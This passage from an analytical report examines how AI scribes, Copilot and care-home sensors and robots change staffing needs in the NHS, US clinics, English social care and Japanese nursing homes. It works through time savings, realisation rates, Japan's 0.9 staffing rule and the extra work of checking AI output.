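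Rotenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes and saw one more patient a week. They made up 32% of adopters, or 43% of those whose use is known. Surgeons gained little. The extra visits are relative, because both adopters and non-adopters were seeing fewer patients by the end of the study. Adopters went from 28.2 visits a week to 26.8, and non-adopters from 26.3 to 24.5. After statistical adjustment, the scribe is associated with a smaller fall, equivalent to 1.7% more visits.

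Pooled estimates leave the size of the saving uncertain. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload (0.71 standard deviations), but most of the studies were of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports a reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, but the margin of error includes an increase.

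Errors were uncommon but sometimes serious. Doctors at UCLA reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, a language model rated the notes for accuracy, and they averaged 4.44 out of 5. London clinicians said the notes rarely invented diagnoses but more often failed to record that a patient did not have a symptom, such as weight loss. The London team did not score the notes because raters in an earlier pilot had disagreed too much.

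The evidence on burnout looks better than the evidence on time, although it rests on questionnaires from people who knew they had the tool. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to explain all the improvement in burnout seen in earlier studies. Doctors may find it less tiring to correct a note than to remember a conversation and write it up.

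Lower exhaustion could matter more for staffing than the time saved. If scribes cut the yearly leaving rate among 10,000 FTE doctors from 5% to 4.5%, 50 more would stay each year, or nearly 250 after five years. By comparison, 1.7% more visits is equivalent to adding 170 FTE doctors. The trials were too short to show whether less exhausted doctors stay longer, so planners should track this possibility but not count it as a saving.

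### The London results

The London figures are the most favourable of the four. The median share of a consultation spent on direct care rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. Direct care here means talking to, listening to or examining the patient without doing anything else, so talking while typing does not count. A scribe that removes the typing therefore raises the figure almost by definition. Patients' overall satisfaction, already high, did not change significantly.

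More seriously, the consultation times exclude work done after the patient had gone, so a doctor who used to type during the visit and now corrects a draft afterwards appears to have saved time. The study also had no comparison group, and every clinician worked without the scribe before working with it.

In the emergency department, the evaluation estimates that each clinician saved 47 minutes a shift. If 9.10 patients take up a full eight-hour shift, 47 minutes is enough time to see about one more. The department recorded a slightly larger increase of 1.26 patients, so something besides the scribe probably contributed, such as busier shifts or better staffing.

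The evaluation uses these results to project 9,259 extra A&E attendances a day across England, assuming that doctors can reuse 80% of the saved time for patients. That is 0.84 extra patients a day for each of England's 11,055 FTE A&E doctors, including those off duty. If a full-time doctor works 220 days a year, each doctor on duty would have to see about 1.4 extra patients a day. That is more than the department achieved in the trial, so the projection is too high even if the trial result is right.

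### Felt time and logged time

The best-known British figure comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents and analyses data, rather than an AI scribe. More than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations took part. Copilot could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day, according to NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*. That is 9.6% of a 7.5-hour working day. Across 505,000 full-time staff, the saving would equal more than 48,000 posts.

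The 43 minutes a day is self-reported by participants, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025), which adds that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. These two figures are inconsistent. Over 20 working days, 43 minutes a day comes to 430,000 hours for the 30,000 people in the trial and more than seven million for 505,000 people.

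People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. At UCSF, 86.5% of 252 surveyed doctors thought their AI scribe had cut their documentation time, but the size of the reduction they reported was not associated overall with the change in the system's logs. The researchers estimated that a doctor whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction, compared with 42.5% for a doctor who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour. Most of the logged saving went to doctors who were slow at writing notes, so a health service that gives them the tool first should expect the average saving to shrink as other doctors start using it.

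Copilot may still be worth buying. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the deal at roughly £120 million, or about £240 per person. If an hour of staff time costs £25, the deal covers its cost once each person has saved just under ten hours over its life. A tool can easily save that much time without changing the number of staff a country needs to train.

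### From saved time to care

If a scribe saves a doctor 20 minutes a day and the clinic fits in 10 more minutes of appointments, the realisation rate (the share of saved time turned into care or lower staffing) is 50%. The other 10 minutes may go on email, a break or an earlier finish.

The five-centre study allows a rough estimate of the realisation rate. Adopters saved 16.0 minutes on notes but only 13.4 minutes of total time in the electronic record, so some of the saving seems to have gone into other screen work. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that this work was checking notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. If an appointment lasts 30 minutes, 28 visits fill 14 hours, and the scribe saves about 23 minutes a week. The extra half-visit takes up 15 of those minutes, which gives a realisation rate of just over 60%. Given the margin of error on the number of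 visits, the true rate could be anything from about a fifth to 100%, a range that includes the 80% assumed in London.

The Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026) reports a survey that asked clinical staff how they would be likely to use a freed hour. Direct patient care came first, but with only 27%, followed by less overtime (17%) and quality or service improvement (13%). When the survey asked about three freed hours, quality improvement came first with 48%. The question was hypothetical, so 27% is not a realisation rate, but it does show what managers can expect if they leave the choice to staff.

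Managers could push the rate up by asking clinicians to see more patients, which none of the five American centres required in return for a scribe. A clinic that took one minute off each of 15 appointments could add a 15-minute slot every day. But the doctor would then lose the calmer day those minutes could have provided, and the UCSF researchers warn that asking for more patients could undo the gain in well-being. One London clinician worried about having to take "patient after patient after patient", and said that typing up a case was part of thinking it through. A planner who counts the full time saving as extra appointments and also assumes a large improvement in retention is probably counting some minutes twice.

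Some technologies save no time. The Health Foundation's evidence review found that barcoding of drugs and equipment was more likely to save staff time than robotic surgery or electronic health records. When a technology saved no time or took up more, it had often made existing tasks longer or added new ones. Electronic records, for example, make information easier to find but leave doctors doing data entry. Services did better when they redesigned the work around the tool, trained staff and paid for cover while staff learned. The question of what happens to saved time also applies to social workers' scribes.

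### Receptionists, coders and secretaries

Substitution may come sooner in administration. A booking doesn't need a clinician's signature, and staff can correct most mistakes with a phone call. Administrative work also comes in longer blocks than nurses' note-taking. In the 2023 exposure ratings, medical secretaries scored about twice as high as registered nurses.

In an invented example, receptionists at a group of practices spend 4,000 hours a year answering 60,000 calls, an average of four minutes each. Software completes 40% of the calls, mostly simple bookings that would have taken three minutes each, and saves 1,200 hours. One in ten of those callers rings back with a problem that takes a receptionist five minutes, which adds back 200 hours. The net saving is 1,000 hours, or a quarter of the receptionists' call time, although the software completes 40% of the calls. The saving would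 be smaller if people called more often because their calls were always answered.

There are few recorded changes in posts, and the clearest is from the University of Wisconsin's health system. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35 as the AI scribe spread. Costs fell by $4.4 million. These are numbers of clinicians, not scribes, but a fall of 86% must have removed much paid work. The result won't translate directly to the NHS, which has few human scribes. The nearest equivalent there is the secretary who types dictated letters. One London clinician used to take about three weeks to finish the letters from a clinic and now takes a few days.

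Replacing a human scribe with AI can also move work back to the doctor. In a pilot with 710 emergency visits, reviewed in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A Massachusetts health system kept its human scribes but made them checkers. Software drafted the note, and a virtual scribe corrected it and put it in the record. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports less after-hours work for clinicians over 50 days.

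The evidence on coders, who translate notes into diagnosis codes for payment and statistics, is about the quality of the notes they work from. Professional coders judged how well each note in a sample of 6,110 from Wisconsin supported the final billing diagnosis. Notes written with the AI scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, and the others scored 5.94. Better notes should reduce the queries coders send to doctors, but because the score is still under 7, somebody still has to check the codes.

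### Higher billing

Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that scribes also increase billing by $167 per adopter per month, and the Massachusetts programme reported better financial productivity. The extra income could come from more visits or from fuller notes that justify a higher charge for the same visit. An extra half a visit a week is about two a month, so $167 a month is about $79 per extra visit. That is a plausible fee for a short appointment, so more visits could explain all of the extra income.

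When providers' income rises because notes are fuller, a public insurer pays more but patients receive no more care. A planner who measures productivity by income would record this as a gain in capacity, so the number of patients treated is a safer measure.

### How far the NHS has got

*NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane, 2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 the NHS announced a major rollout of AI tools to speed up care and cut waiting times, as part of a £10 billion programme. A few weeks earlier, NHS England had announced Copilot access for the 505,000 staff. Individual hospitals are also introducing AI tools. *Implementing AI-Scribing into outpatient clinics to enhance care and reduce burnout*, from Great Ormond Street Hospital, describes how the hospital extended scribes from the trial to its clinics.

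These figures cover plans and access. National counts of how many clinicians use a scribe, and in what share of consultations, are hard to find. A useful progress report would include figures like those from Wisconsin, where 556 clinicians had the tool, against a target of 800, and used it for 64.2% of the notes it could have drafted.

### A checklist for turning a trial result into a planning number

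1. Subtract the change in a comparison group. Without one, the UCLA researchers would have credited Nabla with 41 seconds per note instead of 23.

2. Use logged time, and find out which minutes the log covers. Extreme values matter too. In Wisconsin the reduction in out-of-hours work was no longer statistically significant once the researchers had removed the top 3% of observations.

3. Check the length of follow-up. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, which may partly reflect the novelty of the tool. The five-centre estimates are most reliable for the first five months. Users may improve after that, and suppliers can change the software without notice, so a planner should widen the range for later years.

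4. Count everyone who was offered the tool. HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout* (2025) describes a survey of clinicians who had used a scribe for at least 42 days, which leaves out anyone who gave up earlier. In one emergency department, doctors used the scribe in 11.2% of eligible visits, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of that use. If a trial's average already includes visits without the scribe, as UCLA's does, multiplying it by the share of visits with a scribe would count low use twice.

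5. Find out what people did with the time. Where a study has counted patients, use that count and apply no further realisation rate. Suppose 60% of a country's 10,000 FTE doctors take up a scribe and see 1.7% more patients, as in the five-centre study. The gain is worth about 100 FTE, with a margin of error from 36 to 172. If a study reports only minutes, the planner has to assume a realisation rate and should show the result for a low one and a high one.

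## Social care: care homes, home care and social work

Software that writes notes is most useful to people who spend much of the day writing. Most social care staff instead wash, dress, feed and lift people, which is why care aides scored so low in the 2023 exposure ratings. The most relevant evidence for their jobs is about sensors and robots, and much of it comes from Japan.

### The workforce in England and Japan

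England's adult social care sector had 1.6 million filled posts in 2024/25, according to Care Provider Alliance's *The size and structure of the adult social care sector and workforce* (2025). Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade* reports that the number grew by 22,000 (1.4%) in 2025/26, the slowest rise in four years. Only about 36,000 of the workers are registered nurses, according to the trade publication Nursing in Practice. Most of the others can start after a short induction.

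Skills for Care, the charity that collects data on the sector, most recently put the vacancy rate at 6.2%, or about 96,000 empty posts on any given day. Peart (2026) writes in *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead* that this is the lowest rate since 2015/16 but still three times the rate in the wider economy. If technology saved every worker 6% of their time, the hours saved would roughly match those of the empty posts. But the saved time would be scattered across the workforce, and a spare half hour in a Leeds care home wouldn't help a home in Devon that can't find a night worker.

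Peart also reports that British nationals held 40,000 fewer posts than a year earlier, so people of other nationalities must account for all of the growth in the total. New visa rules could therefore change the supply of care workers faster than any technology is likely to change the demand for them.

In 2022/23, 390,000 people, roughly a quarter of the adult social care workforce, left their roles, and about a third of them left social care altogether, according to King's College London's *State of the adult social care workforce in England*. If better equipment cut departures by a tenth, employers would have 39,000 fewer posts to refill each year, but the sector would keep only about 13,000 more people, because most leavers take another care job.

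Workforce data are less complete for social care than for hospitals. England's workforce data set covers more than 750,000 people at over 21,000 locations, according to First Response Training's *Report reveals adult social care vacancy rate at lowest level*. That is less than half of the workforce, so Skills for Care has to estimate the rest. The data also don't show how many minutes a care worker spends on lifting, laundry or records.

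The number of care workers needed in future depends mainly on how many people will require care. If that number grew by a fifth in England and staffing per person stayed the same, employers would need to fill about 320,000 more posts, on top of today's vacancies. In Japan, the Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard* gives an official estimate of about 2.72 million care workers needed in 2040, some 570,000 (about a quarter) more than in the baseline year. This need is growing while the working-age population shrinks, which explains why Japan has gone further than most countries in funding care technology.

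### What robots did to staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Comparing care homes with and without robots can mislead planners about how robots affect staffing. A well-run home may buy robots and also keep its staff, while another may buy them because it can't recruit. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using differences in local subsidies for robots.

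From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures subsidised care robots, typically paying half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot in 2017. Each prefecture planned how many robots it would subsidise, from none to more than one per nursing home, so a home's location affected its chance of having one. If the plans were connected with staffing only through the robots, staffing differences that match differences in the plans show the robots' effect. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

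Their data cover 857 nursing homes in 2017, of which 26% had at least one robot, broadly defined. The most common type, in 15% of homes, was a monitoring system that tells staff when a resident has left the bed or fallen. Another 8% had devices that help staff move residents, some of which the worker wears.

Robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. All the increase was in "non-regular" staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of 12 per home. The estimates for regular staff were negative, but too uncertain to show a fall.

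These are numbers of people, because the survey didn't record hours. If non-regular care workers work half time, 12 more of them add six FTE. The home's total FTE would stay the same if it also had six fewer regular workers, or if everyone worked shorter hours. Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on FTE may be neutral.

There is some reason to think it was. Japan fixes the prices of publicly insured care, long-stay homes were about 97% full, and the study found no significant effect on revenue growth, so a home could hardly have paid for a quarter more staff working the same hours each. The 28% estimate is also far above the 3% to 8% gap in a simple comparison of staffing. The researchers' explanation, that homes with recruitment problems were more likely to buy robots, is plausible, but the exact figure isn't reliable enough for a planner to put much weight on it. Shorenstein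 APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* presents the result with more confidence than a study without data on hours can support.

The retention results may be more useful. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to call staff retention a problem. Measured turnover among care workers was also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found lower monthly pay for regular nurses, which they interpreted as a sign of lighter work. The work may have been lighter, but nurses might not want lower pay in exchange.

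A later study by the same group, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed homes twice and asked which tasks the robots did. Employment and retention again rose with robot use, mostly among non-regular care workers and in homes with monitoring systems. Staff shifted their effort towards tasks that need human contact. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) dates the surveys to early 2020 and 2022, and reports that productivity and revenue rose by 2% after homes adopted robots. These findings are associations only, and the pandemic fell between the two surveys.

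Homes with robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying too long in one position. But *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, based on more than 1,000 Japanese homes, found fewer ulcers in homes with more full-time-equivalent staff per resident. Some of the improvement in homes with robots may therefore have come from extra staff, and it might be lost if a government used the robots to justify lower staffing.

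### Japan's 0.9 rule

Japan is also the clearest case of a planner changing a staffing norm because of evidence about technology. Its care homes must normally have at least one FTE care worker or nurse for every three residents. Since 2024, private homes with care that use monitoring technology have been able to apply for a lower minimum of 0.9 FTE for every three residents. For a home with 60 residents, this lowers the minimum from 20 FTE to 18.

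The idea came from the care company SOMPO Care, which proposed it to a government panel in December 2021. The Regulatory Reform Council's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023) gives the history and the results for 17 pilot homes. More homes took part in 2024, and the health ministry's slides, *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について* (2025), give their results.

| Pilot | Homes | Residents per worker, before | Residents per worker, after | Fall in staff per resident |
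|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 2.49 | 2.88 | 14% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 5% |
| 2024, homes continuing from 2023 | 3 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 6% |
| 2024, new homes | 6 | 2.66 | 2.91 | 9% |

The 2024 rows are simple averages across the homes. In every row, the average home had more staff than the old rule required, both before and after, so it could have made its whole saving without any change in the rule. Only six of the first 17 homes ended with more than three residents per worker, and the highest figure was 3.3. The new minimum of 0.9 allows 3.33, so the ministry set the limit by the best result rather than the typical one. That is defensible for a rule that homes must apply to use, but the best result would be a poor assumption for a national forecast.

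The Council's account shows that SOMPO Care made other changes alongside the new technology. It moved bed-making, cleaning and meal preparation to assistants so that care workers could concentrate on direct care. It also replaced handover meetings with messages on work devices and bought bathing equipment that let one person do what had taken two. If a home of 60 residents goes from 2.49 residents per worker to 2.88, it needs 3.3 fewer FTE care staff. If it also hires two FTE assistants who don't count towards the ratio, the net reduction is 1.3 FTE, and the wage bill is lower.

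The pilots had no comparison homes, and staff recorded their own time over five days. The first two rounds lasted about two to five months, too short to show much of the effect on turnover or rare accidents. The company that proposed the rule also helped test it.

To use the 0.9 minimum, a home must put sensors in every room, give all care staff headsets or similar devices, and use software for care records. It must then run a trial of at least three months while still meeting the old minimum. The trial must show that direct care takes up a larger share of staff time, that working hours and overtime have fallen, and that neither residents' wellbeing nor staff stress has got worse. A committee that includes care staff reviews the results, and the home reports again every year.

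These are stricter tests than most technology has to pass, but the one for direct care doesn't account for the number of workers. In the six new homes of 2024, direct care rose from 234 to 251 minutes of each eight-hour shift, or 7%, while the number of workers per resident fell by about 9%. Combining the two changes gives roughly 2% less direct care per resident. The difference is small and the calculation rough, but it shows that a home can pass the test without giving residents any more care. A better test would use minutes of direct care per resident per day.

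Care workers objected before the pilots began. After the press reported a plan to allow up to four residents per worker, Japan's association of certified care workers asked 323 of its members for their opinions. *「【緊急】介護施設等における人員配置基準のあり方等に関する調査」報告* (Miyazaki, 2022) summarises the 87 replies. One objection was that a sensor can detect what a resident is doing but can't help. Only 27% of those asked replied, so it's unclear how many care workers agreed, but the objection applies to any monitoring system.

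The ministry's advisory committee was divided, according to *介護現場の生産性向上の推進（改定の方向性）* (2023), a ministry document. One comment was that the word "productivity" made residents sound like objects, and another was that accidents would increase as the technology spread. Others asked for looser rules on night staffing. The regulatory reform panel wanted to extend the 0.9 rule to public nursing homes, whose residents need more care, but the ministry said separate trials were needed first.

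### Why almost no home uses it

By the end of November 2025, nine homes run by three companies were using the 0.9 minimum. About 6,400 homes are of the type that can apply, according to the ministry's *特定施設入居者生活介護・地域密着型特定施設入居者生活介護* (2026), so roughly one in 700 was using it.

This is probably because these homes already had more staff than the old minimum required. The ministry's slides give an average of 2.6 residents per worker in 2023, or 23 FTE for a home with 60 residents. Such a home would have to lose three FTE before it reached the old minimum, and only then would the new one make any difference. A lack of equipment doesn't explain it, since more than 500 of these homes claim a higher technology bonus that requires much the same sensors, headsets and software.

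Payment rules may also discourage Japanese care homes from using technology to reduce staffing. In November 2026 a council that advises Japan's finance minister said that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and either productivity or wages. It suggested that this may be because homes that cut staff after buying technology can lose bonuses that depend on staffing levels, according to Fukushi Shimbun's *介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を 財政審が建議* (2026). The council wants to reduce those bonuses and eventually pay for results, such as residents becoming more independent. It advises on the budget and has an interest in finding savings, but its explanation fits the low uptake.

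The government's long-term target is to change staffing ratios in three types of care home by 33.2% between 2023 and 2040. If this means a third more residents per worker, staff per resident would fall by a quarter. Private homes with care would go from 2.6 residents per worker to almost 3.5, which is more than even the 0.9 rule allows. The target is far more ambitious than the pilots, which achieved an average reduction of between 5% and 14% in homes that had volunteered.

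The forecast depends heavily on which figure planners use. Cutting the 2.72 million care workers that Japan expects to need by a quarter would reduce the number needed by 680,000, more than the whole gap of 570,000. A 5% cut would reduce it by 136,000. Both reductions are too high as forecasts, because many care workers visit people at home or work in day centres, and the pilots did not cover those settings.

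### Sensors at night

Night monitoring is the most common use of sensors in care homes. A mat or radar device shows whether a resident is asleep, breathing normally or getting up, so staff don't have to open every door. Shizuoka City's *介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料* describes a home that switched from hourly to two-hourly rounds for residents the sensor could check. The home kept hourly rounds for anyone who was dying, feverish, restless or likely to fall, and staff changed and turned residents as often as before.

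Suppose a care home has 40 residents and each night check takes one minute. Hourly rounds over a ten-hour night take 400 minutes. If 30 of the residents need checking only every two hours, the home saves 150 minutes, or an eighth of the time of two night workers. The home still needs both workers unless one person can safely cover the whole building, so the saved time goes into care, records or rest.

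The time saved by monitoring devices varies widely between care homes. Japan's health ministry collected time studies from 152 homes that tested the devices between 2020 and 2024. The combined time staff spent on direct care and rounds fell by more than 30% in 17% of homes, but didn't fall in 30% of them. Adding more devices didn't bring larger savings. The combined time didn't fall in 43% of the homes that added the most devices, compared with 26% of those that added the fewest. Some homes probably used the time saved on rounds for direct care, which would leave the combined figure unchanged but might well be better for residents.

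A care home can cut posts only if fewer people must be present. In autumn 2026 Japan's health ministry proposed letting one night worker cover two units in group homes for people with dementia, subject to conditions that include safety measures and the position of the units. Some committee members objected, according to Joint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も*. In a home that now has one worker in each of two units, the change would halve the night staff, a much larger effect than shortening rounds would have. The change would also leave nobody to answer a second alarm while the worker is helping someone in the bathroom.

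### Lifting, bathing and companion robots

Equipment saves the most staff time on tasks that need two people. If two workers spend 20 minutes bathing a resident, the bath takes 40 minutes of staff time. If equipment lets one worker do it in 25 minutes, the home saves 15 minutes of staff time, even though the bath itself is longer. A device that only makes a lift easier for the same two people saves no time, but may prevent back injuries. In a Japanese survey, 14% of people who had left care work gave back pain as a reason.

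Most of the evidence on such devices is weak. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in 2020, 86% agreed that wearable lifting robots reduced physical strain. In a government survey, only 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Reviews cited in the same paper found hints that companion robots improve mood and reduce loneliness, but few studies in which care technology consistently reduced the workload of support staff. Some robots added work because staff had to fix them or help residents use them.

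General-purpose robots could change this, since one machine might carry laundry in the morning and help lift a resident in the afternoon. The Japanese studies don't test that, because each of their robots did only one kind of task. The 2026 paper describes the use of robots in care outside Japan as exploratory and sporadic, but it also describes robots with modern AI as having considerable potential for ageing societies.

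The Japanese time studies can at least put an upper limit on the time saved in the first step. In the homes that continued into 2024, indirect work other than records and communication took about 92 minutes of a 480-minute shift. A robot that did all the fetching, cleaning and tidying without help would therefore save at most 19% of care workers' time. To save more, it would have to touch residents. Nursing staff are more willing to accept robots for heavy or indirect work than for bathing, feeding and companionship, so resistance is likely to grow as robots take on the tasks needed to save more time.

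### Home care and remote visits

Home care workers spend part of their day travelling, which no care home study measures. A phone or video visit saves both the journey and the time in the house, but it can only replace visits that involve no physical help.

Suppose a small home care team makes 100 visits a week, each lasting 30 minutes with ten minutes of travel. Ten of the visits are only to check that someone is well or has taken their tablets. Replacing them with five-minute calls saves 350 minutes out of 4,000, or just under 9%. If one in five calls goes unanswered and the team has to send someone, the saving falls to 270 minutes, or about 7%. The remaining visits are also harder on average.

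A home care worker who visits briefly to remind someone to take a tablet may also notice an empty fridge or a new bruise. Sensors can detect some changes, such as when a person stops going to the kitchen, but someone still has to interpret the alert and go to the house. Planners should include the staff who do this in the staffing total.

### AI note-taking in social work

Social workers assess what people need, arrange care, and protect children and adults who are at risk. They write far more than care workers do, so AI scribes are more useful to them. English councils use these scribes for case notes and assessments.

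A council's claim that AI scribes save hours needs the same scrutiny as similar claims about doctors' scribes. The time saved depends heavily on how carefully social workers check the scribe's draft. Suppose an assessment visit lasts an hour and normally takes 90 minutes to write up. With a scribe, the social worker spends 30 minutes editing and 20 minutes checking, which saves 40 minutes. If checking means listening to the whole recording again, it takes an hour and no time is saved.

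Careful checking matters because other professionals, and perhaps a court, will rely on these records. A scribe that mishears a child, or adds a risk nobody mentioned, puts a false statement in the file. An omission is harder to spot than an invented sentence because nothing on the page looks wrong. The person described may not see the record for months, if ever. The social worker who approves it is accountable for it, so a council that counts on five-minute checks is saving time partly by passing risk to its staff and to families.

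Even a real time saving may not change caseloads. If a social worker completes five such assessments in a 37-hour week, saving 40 minutes on each frees three hours and 20 minutes, or 9% of the week. A manager could raise the caseload from 18 to almost 20. The social worker could instead keep 18 cases and see those families more often, or stop writing reports in the evening. Only the higher caseload reduces the number of social workers a council needs, and it could drive some of them to leave. To find out which happened, a planner needs the number of open cases per FTE social worker before and after the council introduced the scribe, adjusted for case complexity.

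### What families absorb

When paid hours fall, some of the work may pass to relatives and friends, who aren't counted in the workforce. Suppose a council uses sensors and remote calls to cut home care by two hours a week for each of 1,000 people. If a full-time care worker provides 30 hours of care a week, the council needs about 67 fewer full-time equivalent (FTE) care workers. But if relatives take over half of those hours, they do the work of about 33 FTE, and the technology has replaced at most the other half.

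The council's accounts would show the same saving in both cases. To tell them apart, the council has to ask carers how many hours they spent on care before and after the change, including time spent answering alerts. A daughter whose phone rings at 3 a.m. because her father has left his bed is in effect doing the work of night staff. If she then cuts her hours in paid work, costs elsewhere offset part of the saving, and if she works in a care home, she may leave another vacancy there.

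Families may still want the technology. In a Hungarian survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, unpaid carers were very willing to use robots, above all for help with movement, daily tasks and emergency calls. They were more hesitant about using them for feeding and personal care, which take up much of a paid care worker's visit.

There will also be fewer relatives to provide care. According to Fukushi Shimbun, by 2040 Japan will have 4.5 times as many people aged 85 and over as when its care insurance began in 2000, and the number of people aged 40 to 64 for each person over 75 will have fallen to a third. Many family carers and many care workers are aged 40 to 64, so a plan that relies on families to cover reduced paid hours draws on the same shrinking group that supplies paid care.

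## Counting the work that AI adds: checking, monitoring and keeping skills

When services estimate how much time AI saves, they often leave out some of the work it creates for their staff. Someone has to check the output, monitor whether the system still performs well and keep its safety documents up to date, and the time this takes reduces the saving.

### Who does the extra work

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* has the most useful list of the work that AI scribes add in England. The tasks fall into three levels.

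| Level | Work | Likely role | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output | Read, correct and approve the draft | The clinician or social worker who used the tool | Knowing the case well enough to notice what is missing |
| The system over time | Audit samples of records, review incidents, test the tool on different accents | Clinical auditor, data analyst | Sampling, statistics and clinical judgement |
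| The organisation | Buy the tool, write the safety case, assess data protection, connect it to patient records, train staff | Clinical safety officer; IT, legal and data protection staff | Risk assessment, contracts and systems integration |

There are few measurements of the hours this added work takes at any level, and the guidance gives none. The closest figure comes from the five-centre American scribe study, where 2.6 of the 16 minutes saved on notes seem to have gone into other screen work, probably including checking.

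A planner can at least estimate the scale of the time needed for training. One hour of training for each of the 505,000 NHS staff who are getting Copilot would take 505,000 hours, or 337 FTE for a year if one FTE works 1,500 hours a year. Most of this training happens only once, but NHS England tells hospitals to plan for retraining when a product changes.

Hospitals also repeat much of each other's work. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but it makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete, and each NHS body does its own buying. If 200 organisations each spent 500 hours on safety documents and contracts for the same scribe, the total would be 100,000 hours, or 67 FTE for a year. A national team could do much of that work once for all of them. The clinical safety officer is normally a registered clinician, so some of these hours are taken from the workforce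 the tool is supposed to relieve.

### The net saving per case

The effect on a single case is easy to write down:

net saving = minutes saved − minutes of checking − (error rate × minutes per correction)

The error rate here is the share of outputs with a mistake that staff have to fix.

Suppose software drafts referral letters and saves four minutes of typing on each. Checking a draft takes two minutes. One draft in ten has an error that takes ten minutes to put right, because someone has to go back to the record or phone the patient. The net saving is then:

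4 − 2 − (0.10 × 10) = 1 minute

For 100,000 letters a year, the saving falls from 6,667 hours to 1,667, or from 4.4 FTE to 1.1. If the second and third levels of work take another 750 hours a year, the saving falls to 917 hours, or 0.6 FTE. When the tool saves one minute per letter, a service needs 45,000 letters a year to cover those 750 hours. A small clinic can therefore lose time on a tool that saves time in a large hospital.

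Small changes in checking time or the error rate have a large effect on the result. If checking takes three minutes instead of two, or if the error rate is 20% instead of 10%, the saving disappears. If the error rate falls to 5%, the saving rises by half.

Planners using this formula can easily subtract checking time twice. A study that logs all the time doctors spend in their notes already includes time spent editing the draft, so the planner should subtract only checking done elsewhere. Another easy mistake is to assume that staff make no errors without AI. If 4% of the letters that staff write themselves also need a ten-minute correction, AI raises the share of letters needing correction by only 6 percentage points, and the net saving is 1.4 minutes per letter.

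### Checking a sample instead of every case

Checking only some of the letters saves much more time than checking them all. The table below assumes that a third of the errors staff miss are found later and take 30 minutes each to fix, because somebody may already have acted on them. The second row also assumes that 60% of the errors are in a fifth of the letters, such as those that change a medicine, and that the service can pick these letters out. Times in the table are in minutes per letter.

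| Letters checked | Checking | Correcting at once | Correcting later | Net saving | Errors never found, per 100,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Riskiest fifth | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2,667 |
| Random tenth | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 6,000 |

Sampling almost triples the saving, but it moves risk from staff to patients. Most undetected errors will be harmless, but some will harm patients. Checking a random tenth saves only 0.2 minutes more than checking the riskiest fifth and leaves more than twice as many errors in the records, so it's the worse choice unless the service has no idea where the errors are.

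A random sample is better for measuring quality than for catching mistakes. Checking 400 letters takes about 13 hours and is enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points. Detecting rare, dangerous errors takes a much larger sample. If one letter in 1,000 contains such an error, a sample of 400 has a two in three chance of including none of those letters. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, staff would have to check about 3,000 letters and find no such errors, which takes 100 hours. They would have to repeat at least some of this checking after every major software update.

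### Why a named person may check badly

The first row of the table assumes that a person who checks every letter catches every error. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong, suggest that this is much too optimistic.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult its advice. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the group given correct advice and 73% in the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in some cases. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors were better prepared than most hospital staff will be.

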